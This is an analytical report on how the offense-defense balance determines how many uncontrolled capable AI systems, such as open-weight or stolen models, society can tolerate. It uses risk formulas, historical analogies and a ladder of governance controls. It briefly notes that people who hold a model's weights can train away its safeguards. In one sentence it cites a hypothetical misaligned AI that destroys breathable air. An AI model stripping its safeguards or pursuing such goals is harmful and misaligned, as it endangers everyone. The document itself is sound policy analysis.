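# How the offense-defense balance sets how much AI proliferation can be tolerated

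## What is being balanced, and why it bears on the spread of AI

The offense-defense balance is the resources a given attack requires relative to those needed to prevent it or limit its harm, for a stated attacker, target and goal. The idea comes from the study of war. It matters for AI policy because it bears on how many capable AI systems can escape control before catastrophe becomes likely, a question that governments and developers will answer in some form, even if only by default.

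An *uncontrolled capable system* is an AI system able to give serious help with, or carry out, a catastrophic attack, whose use no responsible party can restrict or stop. The plainest case is a sufficiently capable *open-weight model*. Its developer has published the trained parameters (the "weights"), so anyone with the hardware can run and alter it and nobody can recall it. A stolen copy on a criminal group's server counts too. A model with exactly the same knowledge that people can reach only through a company's website doesn't count, as long as the company can refuse requests and close accounts. *Proliferation* is growth in the number of such systems, or of people with access to them, through open release, theft, copying or independent training. (Counting gets awkward quickly, since one published file may amount to ten thousand systems if ten thousand people run it.)

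The *tolerable number*, written N*, is the largest number of uncontrolled capable systems at which the yearly risk of catastrophe stays within an accepted limit. That limit, the *accepted risk*, is a value judgment and can't be measured. The rest is empirical, at least in principle. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 1,000 uncontrolled systems and that the *attempt rate*, the number of serious attacks per system per year, is 0.01. That makes ten attempts a year. If defenses let through one attempt in 10,000, a catastrophe happens about once in a thousand years. If they let through one in 100, it happens about once a decade. The two cases differ only in how well defense holds up against attack, which depends heavily on what each costs.

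### From armies to AI

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the idea its best-known form in his 1978 article *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. The security dilemma is that when one state arms to protect itself, its neighbors become less safe and arm as well, so states that all wanted peace can end up in an arms race or a war. Jervis argued that the outcome depends on whether attack or defense has the advantage, and on whether anyone can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

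Jervis first asked whether a state has to spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar that a rival spends on forces for attack. If it can spend less, arms races tend to die down, because the state can answer its rival's buildup with a smaller one, the rival's next reaction is smaller again, and both settle at a level where they feel reasonably safe. If it has to spend more, each side does better to build forces for attack. Jervis also asked whether a state does better to strike first with the forces it already has, which matters a great deal in a crisis between two armies and much less when the attacker is a terrorist with a laptop.

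The dollar question carries over to AI fairly well. The *defense advantage* is how much a dollar of defense counts against a dollar of attack, and above 1 it favors the defender. It helps the defender enormously if the money buys a *common defense*, one that protects every target at once, such as a software patch installed everywhere, as opposed to guards that each target has to hire for itself. (Spending is only one of several competing measures of the balance.)

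Other parts of the theory carry over less well to AI. Jervis had in mind a few states, each with territory to lose. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, replace those states with society as a whole, which bears the consequences of a model's release. They also point out that one AI system can favor attackers in one field and defenders in another. Jervis's second condition also looks unfavorable for AI, because the skill that finds a hole in a program helps both those who want to patch it and those who want to break in.

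Corsi and colleagues suspect that attackers will often have the easier job, since exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than guarding against all of them. That's plausible as a general tendency, but they give no cost figures and call the overall balance unclear. The Course Correct's *You don't understand the offense-defense balance, pt. 1* goes further and treats the belief in a single balance as the most important misconception in the debate.

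People can also misjudge the balance, even when they have strong reasons to get it right. The Belfer Center anthology devotes a full part to the First World War, which general staffs entered with plans for quick, decisive offensives, but their armies then spent years in trenches.

### Cryptography, and cryptography in reverse

Governments have already lost control of one powerful information technology, and it went well.

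Until the 1970s, serious cryptography needed special machines or mainframes that cost millions. The US Navy paid about $50,000 apiece in 1943 (roughly $1 million today) for its Bombes, the machines that broke the German Enigma cipher. Few organizations could afford such equipment, so agencies such as the US National Security Agency (NSA) could largely decide who had strong encryption. In 1977, three researchers at MIT devised RSA, a method of encryption that British intelligence had found a few years earlier and kept secret. The US government fought the spread of such methods for two decades, partly through export rules. But computers kept getting cheaper and the algorithms spread across borders over the internet, and by about 2000 the government had mostly given up.

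Encryption gave billions of people secure banking, online commerce and private messages. It also let drug dealers communicate privately. On the whole, though, it protected people, because adding one bit to a key takes the user almost no extra computation and doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. So as computing got cheaper for everybody, the defender's lead over brute-force guessing grew.

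Suppose instead that every fall in the price of computing had helped codebreakers more than codemakers. Bank transfers, state secrets and private letters would have become less safe each year. A researcher who published a better codebreaking method would have harmed everyone who relied on encryption. The government's attempt to keep the algorithms secret would have been justified, but it would still have failed because hardware was cheap, copying was free, and people believed in publishing. So no one can judge whether proliferation is good or bad without knowing which side the technology helps.

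A small part of this reversed history did happen in April 2017, when a group of hackers published code that the NSA had developed to attack Microsoft Windows. Nobody could take the code back. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but it protected only the machines whose owners had installed it. In June, Russian military hackers used the code against Ukraine, and the attack spread around the world and caused about $10 billion in damage.

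Like cryptography, AI is expensive to create and cheap to copy. The cost of reaching any fixed level of ability also falls as chips improve and researchers find more efficient ways to train. If a dollar buys three times as much effective training each year, a model that costs $1 billion to train today will cost about $4 million in five years. That brings in many more developers, any of whom might have their model stolen or decide to publish it.

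The comparison with RSA has limits. Encryption runs on any phone, whereas the largest AI models need racks of specialized chips, and someone who steals the weights still has to find somewhere to run them. Until smaller models catch up, governments can therefore try to control the hardware, an option they never had with RSA. Society also had well over a decade between RSA's publication and its general use, because home computers could not run it comfortably until the early 1990s. The equivalent for AI is the *adaptation buffer*, the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability, in which people can build defenses. At the rate of price decline supposed above, this buffer may not last a decade.

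### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) uses a thought experiment to show how bad the reversed case could get. Nuclear bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, but physicists didn't know in advance that bombs would require them. Suppose that a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Secrecy would have failed sooner or later, because other physicists would have discovered the method independently. Nobody could have removed all the glass and metal from circulation. Some people would have destroyed cities out of hatred, delusion or curiosity.

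Bostrom hypothesizes that at some level of technology, the devastation of civilization becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, which is roughly the present one, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, and countries can't reliably solve their worst coordination problems. People's motives also vary widely enough to include an "apocalyptic residual", those who would destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

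Bostrom describes several kinds of vulnerability, including technologies that would tempt powerful states to strike first. The most relevant to uncontrolled AI is "easy nukes", mass destruction within reach of small groups. The more harm one successful attack does, the less easy it has to be to threaten civilization. Bostrom imagines a world where five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear device in a year. That would be terrible, but most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, he expects civilization to be destroyed within a few years. In this report's terms, N* might be in the hundreds for one weapon and zero for another that is no harder to make.

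Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which in a world of eight billion would be over 8,000 people. He guesses that halving that group would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows within several orders of magnitude how destructive the new technology would be, and so a factor of two rarely decides whether civilization survives. The same would be true of halving the number of uncontrolled AI systems, if the uncertainty is about whether the world is far above or far below the danger threshold. If instead attacks are rare and each has its own small chance of success, halving the number of systems roughly halves the yearly risk.

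Cheap weapons of mass destruction haven't appeared so far. *AI and Cheap Weapons*, an essay on how AI might spread them, attributes this to the technical, financial and logistical barriers around nuclear and biological weapons, reinforced by nonproliferation efforts. The worry is that AI would lower the technical barrier in particular by providing expert help on demand.

Bostrom argues that a general ability to survive such technologies would require preventive policing good enough to intercept almost anyone who starts preparing an attack. It would also require global governance strong enough that no country can opt out, since a single unpoliced country would be enough to doom the rest. His most extreme illustration is a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and software flags suspicious behavior for human review. He estimates that it would cost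 about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output. He also argues that such a system takes years to build, so a society that waits until the danger is obvious may start too late.

Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. He doesn't conclude that the world should build the Panopticon, and he acknowledges the main objection, that such tools could protect a despot from rebellion and that if the wrong people took control of a world government, they might never allow a correction. He describes even a system kept on standby as "turnkey totalitarianism".

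The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, adds that heavy surveillance could enlarge the group it is meant to stop, because repression radicalizes people. This is a conjecture, since his main illustration is a character in a novel. But it matters for the arithmetic, because if strict controls raise the attempt rate, that increase offsets part of the risk reduction they provide.

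Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, takes the danger seriously but wants an answer that keeps most of the benefits of liberal institutions. He describes a continuum from the Vulnerable World Hypothesis to a "Friendly World Hypothesis", under which civilization-ending capabilities of this kind are very unlikely ever to appear. N* is one way to express where the world sits on that continuum. Nielsen also observes that physics alone doesn't determine the position. Whether a germ can start a pandemic depends partly on what people's immune systems can already fight, and defenders can sometimes change facts like that.

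### A ladder of controls

Between leaving AI alone and watching everybody there is a lot of room. *Regime strength* is how far controls on AI reach and how much they intrude. In rising order:

1. **Voluntary safeguards with open release:** developers decide for themselves what to test and what to block, and anyone may publish a model's weights.
2. **Vetted access:** developers keep dangerous capabilities behind an interface and open them only to users whose identity and purpose they have checked.
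3. **Licensing and secured model weights:** the state requires a license to develop the most capable models, and license holders must guard the weights against thieves and spies.
4. **Compute monitoring and caps:** governments keep track of large concentrations of AI chips and limit how much computing a training run may use.
5. **An inspected international halt:** states agree to stop training beyond a set level and admit inspectors to check that the others have stopped too.
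6. **Pervasive surveillance:** authorities watch individuals closely enough to interrupt an attack in preparation.

Controls of different strengths can coexist. Corsi and colleagues contrast GPT-4, which OpenAI opened first to approved developers and then more widely, with BLOOM, a language model whose weights and code anyone could download. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), most risk management was still voluntary as of February 2026, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into law. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Such safeguards work best while the developer still runs the model, because someone who has the weights can often train the safeguards away.

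Vetted access and secured weights work by keeping AI systems from spreading. Compute monitoring might also catch someone running a large stolen model, but once a dangerous model fits on ordinary hardware in thousands of homes, little short of surveillance can control it. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, a post about AI and cheap weapons, argues that the more proliferation a society allows early on, the more invasive its later enforcement has to be. If that's right, people who fear mass surveillance have a reason to accept some modest controls now. But the argument holds only where attack has the advantage. Where defense has it, as with encryption, early controls mostly keep protection away from people who could have used it.

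Which rung makes sense depends on an estimate of N*. The first step is to choose a measure of the balance, since a ratio of costs and a rate of successful attacks can point in different directions. One can then calculate N* from that measure, an attempt rate and an accepted risk. The inputs need separate estimates for cyber, biological and physical attack, because evidence about software patches is of very little use for judging vaccines. Those estimates have to be combined with some care, as an attacker who finds one route well defended can try another. There is no sound basis for choosing controls until these steps are done, and the choice needs revising whenever a new model or a new defense changes the inputs.

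## Choosing a measure of the offense-defense balance

The standard measure is a ratio of costs. Critics of offense-defense theory had complained that nobody agreed on what the balance was or how to measure it. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, answered them with a definition: the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If it takes $3 billion of forces to get past $1 billion of defenses, the balance is 3:1, and anything above 1:1 favors defense. (Some writers turn the fraction upside down, so it pays to check before comparing two people's numbers.)

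Even when the ratio is 3:1 in the defender's favor, an attacker with ten times the defender's money can afford the higher cost and get through.

### What to fix before calculating a ratio

A claim that AI has pushed the balance in cyberattacks to 1:2 needs to specify the attacker and the target. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) describes six kinds of attacker, from governments with large teams and secret tools to thrill seekers who run software they found online. An employee with a grudge may need very little skill because they already have access. Targets differ just as much. A major bank can pay people to watch its network day and night, but a small firm can't. Lohn also notes that the target and the defender are often different parties, since a firm may buy antivirus software from one company and rely on others to patch the programs it uses. Whoever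 calculates the ratio therefore has to decide whose spending counts as defense.

The offense-defense balance also depends on the attacker's goal. In The Course Correct's essay, an invented country called Countryland wants half the territory of mountainous Nationplace, and has to spend three dollars for every dollar Nationplace spends on defense. If Countryland wants all of Nationplace, the ratio might fall to 1:1, because Nationplace's small population would have to spread itself thinly over the whole country. If Nationplace makes only the smaller attack harder, Countryland may therefore attempt the larger one. With AI, an attacker might want to make one town ill or to start a pandemic, and the ratio for the first goal is a poor guide to the ratio for the second.

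The level of spending matters because Glaser and Kaufmann count what the defender *has deployed*, which may be almost nothing. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organizations that lag behind in security, calls it a trivial result that some investment in attack beats no investment in defense. It's trivial, but easy to forget. Take a clinic that has spent $1,000 on security, and suppose a criminal can break in for $500. The balance is 1:2. If $20,000 of better security would raise the criminal's cost to $200,000, the balance at that level is 10:1. Both ratios are correct for the same clinic, criminal and AI model, but the second describes a clinic that may never exist. (The ratio can also keep moving as both sides spend more.)

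A ratio also needs a deadline attached, because a defense that is cheap for someone with five years to prepare may be impossible for someone with a week. In May 2017, a company could protect itself against the leaked NSA code by installing a free patch. When the attack arrived in June, no amount of money could protect the machines it had already hit.

Even for a specific pair of opponents, a weapon's effect on the balance can depend on how the defender buys and uses it. In *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, Cogan and Panda assess how drones affect Taiwan's defense against China, using four indicators derived from Glaser and Kaufmann: cost, territorial goals, optimality (roughly, whether each side makes the best choices open to it) and how armies use their forces. They find that drones can help Taiwan by wearing down an invader and complicating its supply lines, but that Taiwan also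 has to buy them at a sensible price, keep producing them and change how its forces fight.

### Which measure suits a question about numbers

Lohn lists several uses of "offense-defense balance" other than this ratio. The concept was originally meant for judging how likely war is. Some writers infer an offensive advantage when defenders' spending outpaces attackers', but that inference is shaky because defenders may simply have more to lose. Attackers' costs are also poorly known: Lohn cites estimates for offensive cyber operations that differ by a factor of a million.

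Others measure the balance by the damage that attacks do. For cyberattacks, the answer depends on the kind of damage, because financial losses have been large while military effects have been fairly muted, including in Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Others look at vulnerability, since a small state that can threaten a richer one's computer networks gains influence even if it never attacks. Some also count difficulty or inconvenience, such as the burden of remembering thirty passwords because the world leans too far toward offense.

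Lohn doubts that a single definition of the offense-defense balance is feasible or even desirable. He also thinks that deciding which side is ahead probably isn't very useful, because the goal is to push the balance toward defense either way. He would rather ask how AI will shift it.

That's good advice for someone deciding which security research to fund, but estimating N* requires knowing the level of the balance as well as the direction it is moving. Going from stopping 90 percent of attempts to stopping 99 percent is a big improvement, but with 1,000 attempts a year, ten would still succeed.

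Measures of the next dollar's effect have the same gap. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), which models an arms race in cybersecurity AI, writes *q* for insecurity, *a* for the attacker's investment in AI and *d* for the defender's, and defines

R = (∂q/∂a) / (−∂q/∂d)

The numerator of R is how much one more unit of attack AI raises insecurity, and the denominator is how much one more unit of defensive AI lowers it. A higher R therefore favors offense, and when R is below 1, the next unit does more good in defense than harm in attack. Once a race is under way, R gains an extra term, because attack AI also erodes the value of existing defenses. R is useful for deciding where to spend money, but in this model its formula is the same whether *q* is large or small. A world where one attack in a million succeeds could have the same R as a world where half of them succeed, but a very different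 N*.

To calculate N*, we need the chance that a serious attempt ends in catastrophe, given the defenses that people will actually have in place. Defenders can lower that chance by blocking the attack or by limiting the harm. For example, a vaccine stockpile may keep an outbreak below the level that counts as a catastrophe, even if it doesn't prevent any releases of the pathogen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise ties the offense-defense balance to both the likelihood and the severity of harm.

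The cost ratio helps predict this chance because it indicates how much protection extra spending would buy, but it can't replace the chance as a measure. Suppose a $100,000 defense raises the cost of breaking into a target to $1 million, a ratio of 10:1 in the defender's favor. If 200 of 10,000 targets haven't bought the defense, an attacker who can choose among them will go after one of the 200 and usually succeed. Defense can also succeed when the ratio favors the attacker. Protecting a president costs far more than a rifle, but presidents mostly survive because the government pays for the protection.

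A success rate also depends on what counts as success. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) compared how often AI agents attacked and defended successfully in live hacking contests, where teams attack each other's machines while keeping their own running. When a successful defense had to keep the service running as well as stop the intruder, the difference between the two rates wasn't statistically significant. The paper calls this near-parity, which somewhat overstates the result, since a test can fail to detect a real difference. The stricter definition still seems right for estimating risk, because a hospital that shuts down all its computers to keep hackers out still loses the use of them.

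### When either side might attack

Everything so far assumes that one side attacks and the other defends. The Course Correct essay drops this assumption and lets Nationplace attack. Countryland is flat and exposed, and Nationplace has built its forces for offense, so Countryland needs six dollars to resist each dollar of attack, a balance of 1:6.

For every dollar Nationplace spends, Countryland must spend three dollars to attack or six to defend. Countryland is at a disadvantage either way, but attacking costs it half as much as defending. Nationplace also gets more from attacking, because a dollar it spends on attack offsets six of Countryland's, compared with three for a dollar spent on defense. Both countries therefore have a reason to attack, even though the balance favors defense three to one when Countryland is the attacker.

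The essay captures this with the *compound offense-defense balance*, a measure it takes from Glaser and Kaufmann, which multiplies the two ratios:

3:1 × 1:6 = 3 × 1/6 = 1/2, or 1:2

A product below 1 means that each side has a comparative advantage in offense. Countryland could change this by building an enormous wall along its borders. If the wall improves its position as a defender against Nationplace from 1:6 to 1:1, the product rises to 3:1, and both countries do better to defend.

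But the wall also runs along the border with a third country, Stateground, which has a secret stockpile of highly contagious biological weapons. Stateground had never used them because it feared the disease would spread back to its own people, and it couldn't afford biodefenses to prevent that. The wall removes much of this fear, so the essay supposes that the compound balance between Countryland and Stateground falls to 1:50. The geometric mean of the two compound balances is then √(3 × 0.02), or about 1:4, so the system as a whole favors offense even though Countryland only built a wall.

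The numbers are invented, and the essay says that how to combine the balances is an open question. Averaging seems like a bad choice for catastrophes, because a quiet border with Nationplace doesn't offset a plague from Stateground. The essay mentions weighting each conflict by its expected harm, or watching for any single conflict that crosses a danger threshold, and both look more sensible. It also concedes that the problem might disappear if many people still crossed the border. But the broader point, that a defense can remove what was holding an attacker back, doesn't depend on walls that stop germs.

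The compound balance adds little to the ordinary one for lone attackers, because a terrorist with an open-weight model isn't choosing between attacking a city and defending against it. It matters more between rival states, where the essay warns that defenses such as anti-ballistic missiles can be very destabilizing. A rival may take them as preparation for a first strike, which sets off the security dilemma and can raise the attempt rate. The essay puts misaligned AI systems and well-funded terrorist groups in the same category as rival states, because governments may want to strike them first.

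Even a real shift toward defense can initially leave states worse off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage. As the advantage shifts toward offense, their welfare falls and then partly recovers, so they do worst somewhere in between. If that's right, two states that start where offense has a strong advantage could lose from a modest improvement in defense and gain only from a large one.

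### What makes systems spread

The chance that an attempt succeeds is only part of the estimate, since N* has to be compared with the number of systems that will be in circulation. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah are more helpful on that number. They list six elements that shape whether AI helps attackers or defenders: raw capability, accessibility and control, adaptability, the method of release, safeguards, and the social and political context.

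Accessibility covers who may use a system as it stands, what they pay and how much they can do with it. The release method covers how copies get out and how easily they run elsewhere. The paper's example is GPT-J, a fully open language model with 6 billion parameters, which is small enough to deploy easily. Somebody used it to create WormGPT, a model for cybercriminals. Adaptability covers what people can turn a system into. They can retrain it for a new purpose or "distill" it, which means training a much smaller model to imitate it. A distilled model may run on a phone. A count of uncontrolled systems therefore has to include any derived systems that are still capable enough to be dangerous.

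Corsi and colleagues see access control as a bottleneck because a system that few people can reach can't do much harm, however capable it is. Restricting access also limits the good a system can do, and most factors in the taxonomy similarly affect both harm and benefit. In the paper's worked example, on disinformation, a model with deep medical knowledge can write more convincing false health advice and can also help people spot it.

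The taxonomy doesn't show which side AI favors, because it has no units or weights and the paper leaves measurable indicators to future work. It's still a decent checklist because it helps keep the inputs separate. Open release increases the number of systems, international tension probably raises the attempt rate, and capability affects both which systems to count and how often their attacks succeed. Someone who combines these into a general impression that "AI favors offense" can easily count the same fact twice.

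### Does the balance ever change much?

If the offense-defense balance hardly ever changed, a rough estimate from history would be enough. *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (Tabarrok, 2023) argues that large shifts are rare even during technological revolutions. The cost of computing has fallen by seven orders of magnitude since the 1970s, yet hackers haven't taken over the internet, and viruses and ransomware threaten only a small share of its economic value. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by six orders of magnitude with no noticeable change in biological attacks. War deaths per capita show almost no long-run trend from 1400 to 2013, although armies went from swords and horses to airstrikes and tanks.

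His tentative explanation is that attackers also have to defend. An invader must hold what it conquers, and hackers need good security of their own, so a technology that makes attack easier may not change the balance of power much.

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, replies that war deaths don't measure the balance. Strong defenses can make a war longer and bloodier, as in the First World War. He also reads the same graph less cheerfully: wars that killed more than 100 of every 100,000 people in the world don't appear before 1600, and they do afterward. (A commenter objects that this may only show wars getting bigger. The English Civil War killed about 4.5 percent of the population, by the commenter's figure, but barely registers in a worldwide total.)

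O'Keefe's other objections seem more important here. A temporary offensive advantage can be enough to wipe out a society, which then gains nothing if defense catches up later. Some attackers also have nothing to defend. O'Keefe's example is a misaligned AI that makes the air unbreathable and doesn't need to breathe, but the objection applies equally to Bostrom's apocalyptic residual. Tabarrok's explanation is therefore weakest for the people who would be most dangerous with an uncontrolled system.

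The historical record is also compatible with large changes in the balance, partly because people build defenses. *A theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance* gives the example of accurate long-range rifles, which let an assassin shoot at a president from half a kilometer away. The post argues that the Secret Service only had to buy an armored car and bulletproof glass, not accept more assassinations. The more valuable the target, the more its defenders can afford to spend on neutralizing a new weapon. This is a good argument against predicting disaster from a new weapon alone, but even on this account the cost ratio moved and somebody had to pay for the defenses. Commenters on the post add that it assumes defenders can afford a countermeasure and have time to build it, which they may not if the shift is fast enough.

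The other reason is that people avoid putting valuable things where they expect to lose them. In the reversed history of cryptography, where codebreakers keep the upper hand, far less commerce would have moved online. Hackers might then threaten the same small share of a much smaller internet. Anyone looking at that share would conclude that the balance was stable, because the activities too exposed to attack would never have grown large enough to appear in the figures.

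The genome evidence is thin because only the last few years of the price decline could have led to more attacks, and that is a short time in which to look for such rare events. We shouldn't expect more attacks when a tool goes from a thousand times too expensive for terrorists to a hundred times too expensive.

Tabarrok is still right that it's a mistake to compare future attacks with today's defenses. But an estimate of N* can include a future defense only from the date it will be in place, and only if someone is likely to pay for it.

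## Calculating how many uncontrolled systems can be tolerated

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that a dual-use technology should be allowed to spread if it favors defense, but not if it favors offense and could cause a catastrophe. This rule is sensible, but it doesn't help much with a technology that favors defense somewhat and that a few hundred people already have. In that case we need to know how many uncontrolled systems can be tolerated, and a short calculation can give a rough number. The inputs below are made up, so the results aren't forecasts, but they show which inputs matter most and where the calculation fails.

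### The basic formula

Suppose there are N uncontrolled capable systems. Each makes *a* serious attempts per year, and each attempt has a chance *s* of ending in catastrophe. Then

yearly risk = N × a × s

If R is the accepted risk, the largest number of systems that keeps within it is

N* = R / (a × s)

(Adding risks up like this overcounts slightly, because two attacks might succeed in the same year. At a total of 1 percent the error is negligible.)

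Terrorism analysts use a similar formula. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Danger Zone* reviews more than 60 articles and reports, which mostly treat terrorism risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence. In this report's formula, N × a is the threat, *s* is the vulnerability, and the definition of a catastrophe fixes the consequence.

The next step is to connect *s* to what each side spends. Economists who study conflicts, lawsuits and sports use *contest functions*, which turn the efforts of the contestants into chances of winning. In the simplest kind, your chance is your own effort divided by everybody's effort. Adapted to attacks on many targets, it becomes

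s = A / (A + rD/k)

A is what the attacker spends on one attempt, D is total defense spending, k is the number of targets that share it, and r is the defense advantage. So D/k is the money that protects each target, and each of those dollars counts as much as r of the attacker's. An attacker who spends r times as much as the target's defenders has an even chance of success. According to Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, four kinds of derivation lead to this ratio form, which makes it a reasonable default but doesn't show that attacks with AI follow it.

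Now let A be $1 million, D $10 billion and k 1,000, so that $10 million protects each target. Let *a* be 0.01, or one serious attempt per system per century, and let the accepted risk be 0.01 a year. If r = 1, then

s = 1 / (1 + 10) ≈ 0.09

N* = 0.01 / (0.01 × 0.09) ≈ 11

Defenders outspend the attacker ten to one at every target, and this world can still tolerate only eleven systems. Changing one input at a time gives:

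| Case | s | N* |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values (r = 1, 1,000 targets) | 0.09 | 11 |
| Defense advantage of 10 | 0.01 | 101 |
| Common defense (k = 1) | 0.0001 | about 10,000 |
| AI makes the attacker's $1 million worth $10 million | 0.5 | 2 |
| Accepted risk of 0.001 instead of 0.01 | 0.09 | 1 |

A common defense raises N* by a factor of about 900 for the same money, because the whole $10 billion now protects each target. So the number of targets sharing a defense is at least as important to estimate as the defense advantage, although debates about the offense-defense balance mostly concern the advantage. This is an extreme case, however, since it requires a defense that works everywhere.

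Putting the two formulas together gives

N* = (R/a) × (1 + rD/(kA))

r = 1 is not a threshold. A world with a defense advantage well above 1 can still tolerate very few systems if it has many targets and spends little on defending them. Even with no defense at all, N* is 1 in this example, because a single system attacks only once a century.

N* is a limit, and the actual number of systems tends to rise as training gets cheaper. For example, an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 cost $5 in 2021 (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*).

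### How long a civilization lasts at a constant risk

An accepted risk of 1 percent a year may sound cautious, but it gives an even chance of catastrophe within 69 years.

Sotos (2019), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, does this kind of calculation to estimate how long civilizations survive once many individuals have the power to end them. The model has two variables. E is the number of people or groups with that power, and P is the chance that any one of them uses it in a given year. The chance of surviving *y* years is

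(1 − P)^(Ey)

and the median survival time is about 0.7/(EP) years. If a million people could end civilization, and each had a one in 100 million chance of doing so in any year, the median would be about 70 years. For Earth, Sotos draws on PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, to estimate E, and gets a median of decades to centuries even with optimistic assumptions about how rarely people would act.

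That result depends heavily on P staying constant. A near miss would probably lead governments to restrict access or spend more on defense, and either would change the odds for everyone. Sotos also assumes that the actors are independent and that their attacks never fail, so the offense-defense balance enters only through E, by limiting who has the power. This works for asking why the galaxy seems so quiet, but it's awkward for judging a defense that stops half of all attempts and leaves the other half as dangerous as before. Splitting P into *a* and *s* fixes that but requires estimating one more number.

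### Averages can mislead

Sotos remarks that survival is shorter if P varies. That's true if some actors are more dangerous than others (though the effect is tiny when every P is small), but false if all actors share the same P and we don't know what it is. Suppose the total yearly risk is either 0.1 percent or 1.9 percent, with even odds. The chance of getting through a century is then about 53 percent, compared with 37 percent at a known risk of 1 percent. The chance is higher because the risk may have been low all along, not because uncertainty makes anyone safer.

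The same issue can badly distort an estimate of N*. Suppose an analyst thinks *s* is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.001 and keeps the other inputs as above. N* is then either 10 or 1,000. The analyst should average the two values of *s*, which gives 0.0505 and an N* of about 20. Averaging the two values of N* instead gives 505, but a world with that many such systems would face roughly a 20 percent chance of catastrophe in the first year, almost all of it from the possibility that *s* is 0.1.

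Multiplying averages can also give the wrong N*. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, criticizes the terrorism formula partly because it ignores correlations among its terms. Suppose half of the systems belong to people who make 0.018 serious attempts a year and half to people who make 0.002, for an average of 0.01. Suppose also that attempts succeed 17 percent of the time in one half and 1 percent in the other, for an average of 9 percent. With these same averages, N* is about 6 if the people who make more attempts are also the more skilled, but about 38 if they are the less skilled.

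I expect this to matter a lot for AI, because expert help on demand is most useful to people who are eager to attack but incompetent. If most of the threat so far has come from such people, their future attempts will fail less often than past attacks suggest.

### When both sides spend more

In the contest formula, only the ratio of spending matters. If attackers and defenders both spend a hundred times as much, *s* and N* don't change. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that this is often wrong. They also think AI makes the mistake more serious, because software is cheap to copy and improve, so progress in AI works much like a large increase in both sides' investment.

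The calculation starts with a function F(A, D), which gives the success an attacker can expect when it invests A and the defender invests D. One can then see how F changes as A and D grow in a fixed ratio.

The first case is a ground invasion along a front with ten points where the attacker might strike. A unit is the largest force that can usefully fight at one point. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly. The attacker masses its troops at a few points and loses two soldiers for each defender it has to overcome. If each side has one unit, the attacker sends everything to one point, meets a tenth of a unit there, and gets 0.8 units through. If each side has two or three units, 1.2 get through. With four units each, 0.8 get through, and with five, none do, because the defender is now strong enough at every point to stop the attack.

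More investment therefore helps offense at first and defense later, a pattern Garfinkel and Dafoe call offensive-then-defensive scaling. They suggest that France might have done better in 1940 if both sides had had twice the resources, since cost was one reason France didn't extend the Maginot Line, its chain of border fortifications, along the Belgian border. They also report that a much more detailed model of ground combat, with several dozen parameters, predicts the same pattern.

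Their second case is the search for *zero days*, software vulnerabilities that the developer and users don't know about. If a program has V vulnerabilities and each side finds them at random, the attacker can expect to hold

A × (V − D) / V

zero days, where A and D are the numbers that each side finds. With ten vulnerabilities and equal effort, the attacker expects 0.9 zero days when each side finds one, 2.5 when each finds five, 0.9 again when each finds nine, and none when both find all ten. At low effort, this agrees with an older argument that hunting for bugs barely helps defenders, because attackers will rarely find the same ones.

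If one zero day is enough for a catastrophe, N* depends on the chance that the attacker has at least one, rather than on the expected number. In the same example, that chance is 90 percent when each side finds one vulnerability, 99.6 percent when each finds five, and still 90 percent when each finds nine. Finding more vulnerabilities therefore gives the defender almost no protection until it has found nearly all of them. But if the attack needs two zero days, the defender is completely safe after finding nine. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on an Iranian nuclear facility, used four. Requiring attackers to chain several vulnerabilities together can therefore raise N* long before anyone has found all of them.

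Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce the pattern. First, fully protecting any one route stops attacks along it. Second, a defender that spends enough can fully protect every route. Third, a defender that spends less than that leaves gaps the attacker can use. Fourth, one open route is enough for the attacker to achieve real success, and an attacker with no open route fails.

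Missile defense probably doesn't meet the second condition. Suppose a warship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor works 80 percent of the time. If ten missiles are fired, two get past, and if a hundred are fired, twenty do. The ship can't surround itself with a wall of interceptors, because they would get in one another's way. Defensive drones might do better because they can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn, but Garfinkel and Dafoe think this is far from certain.

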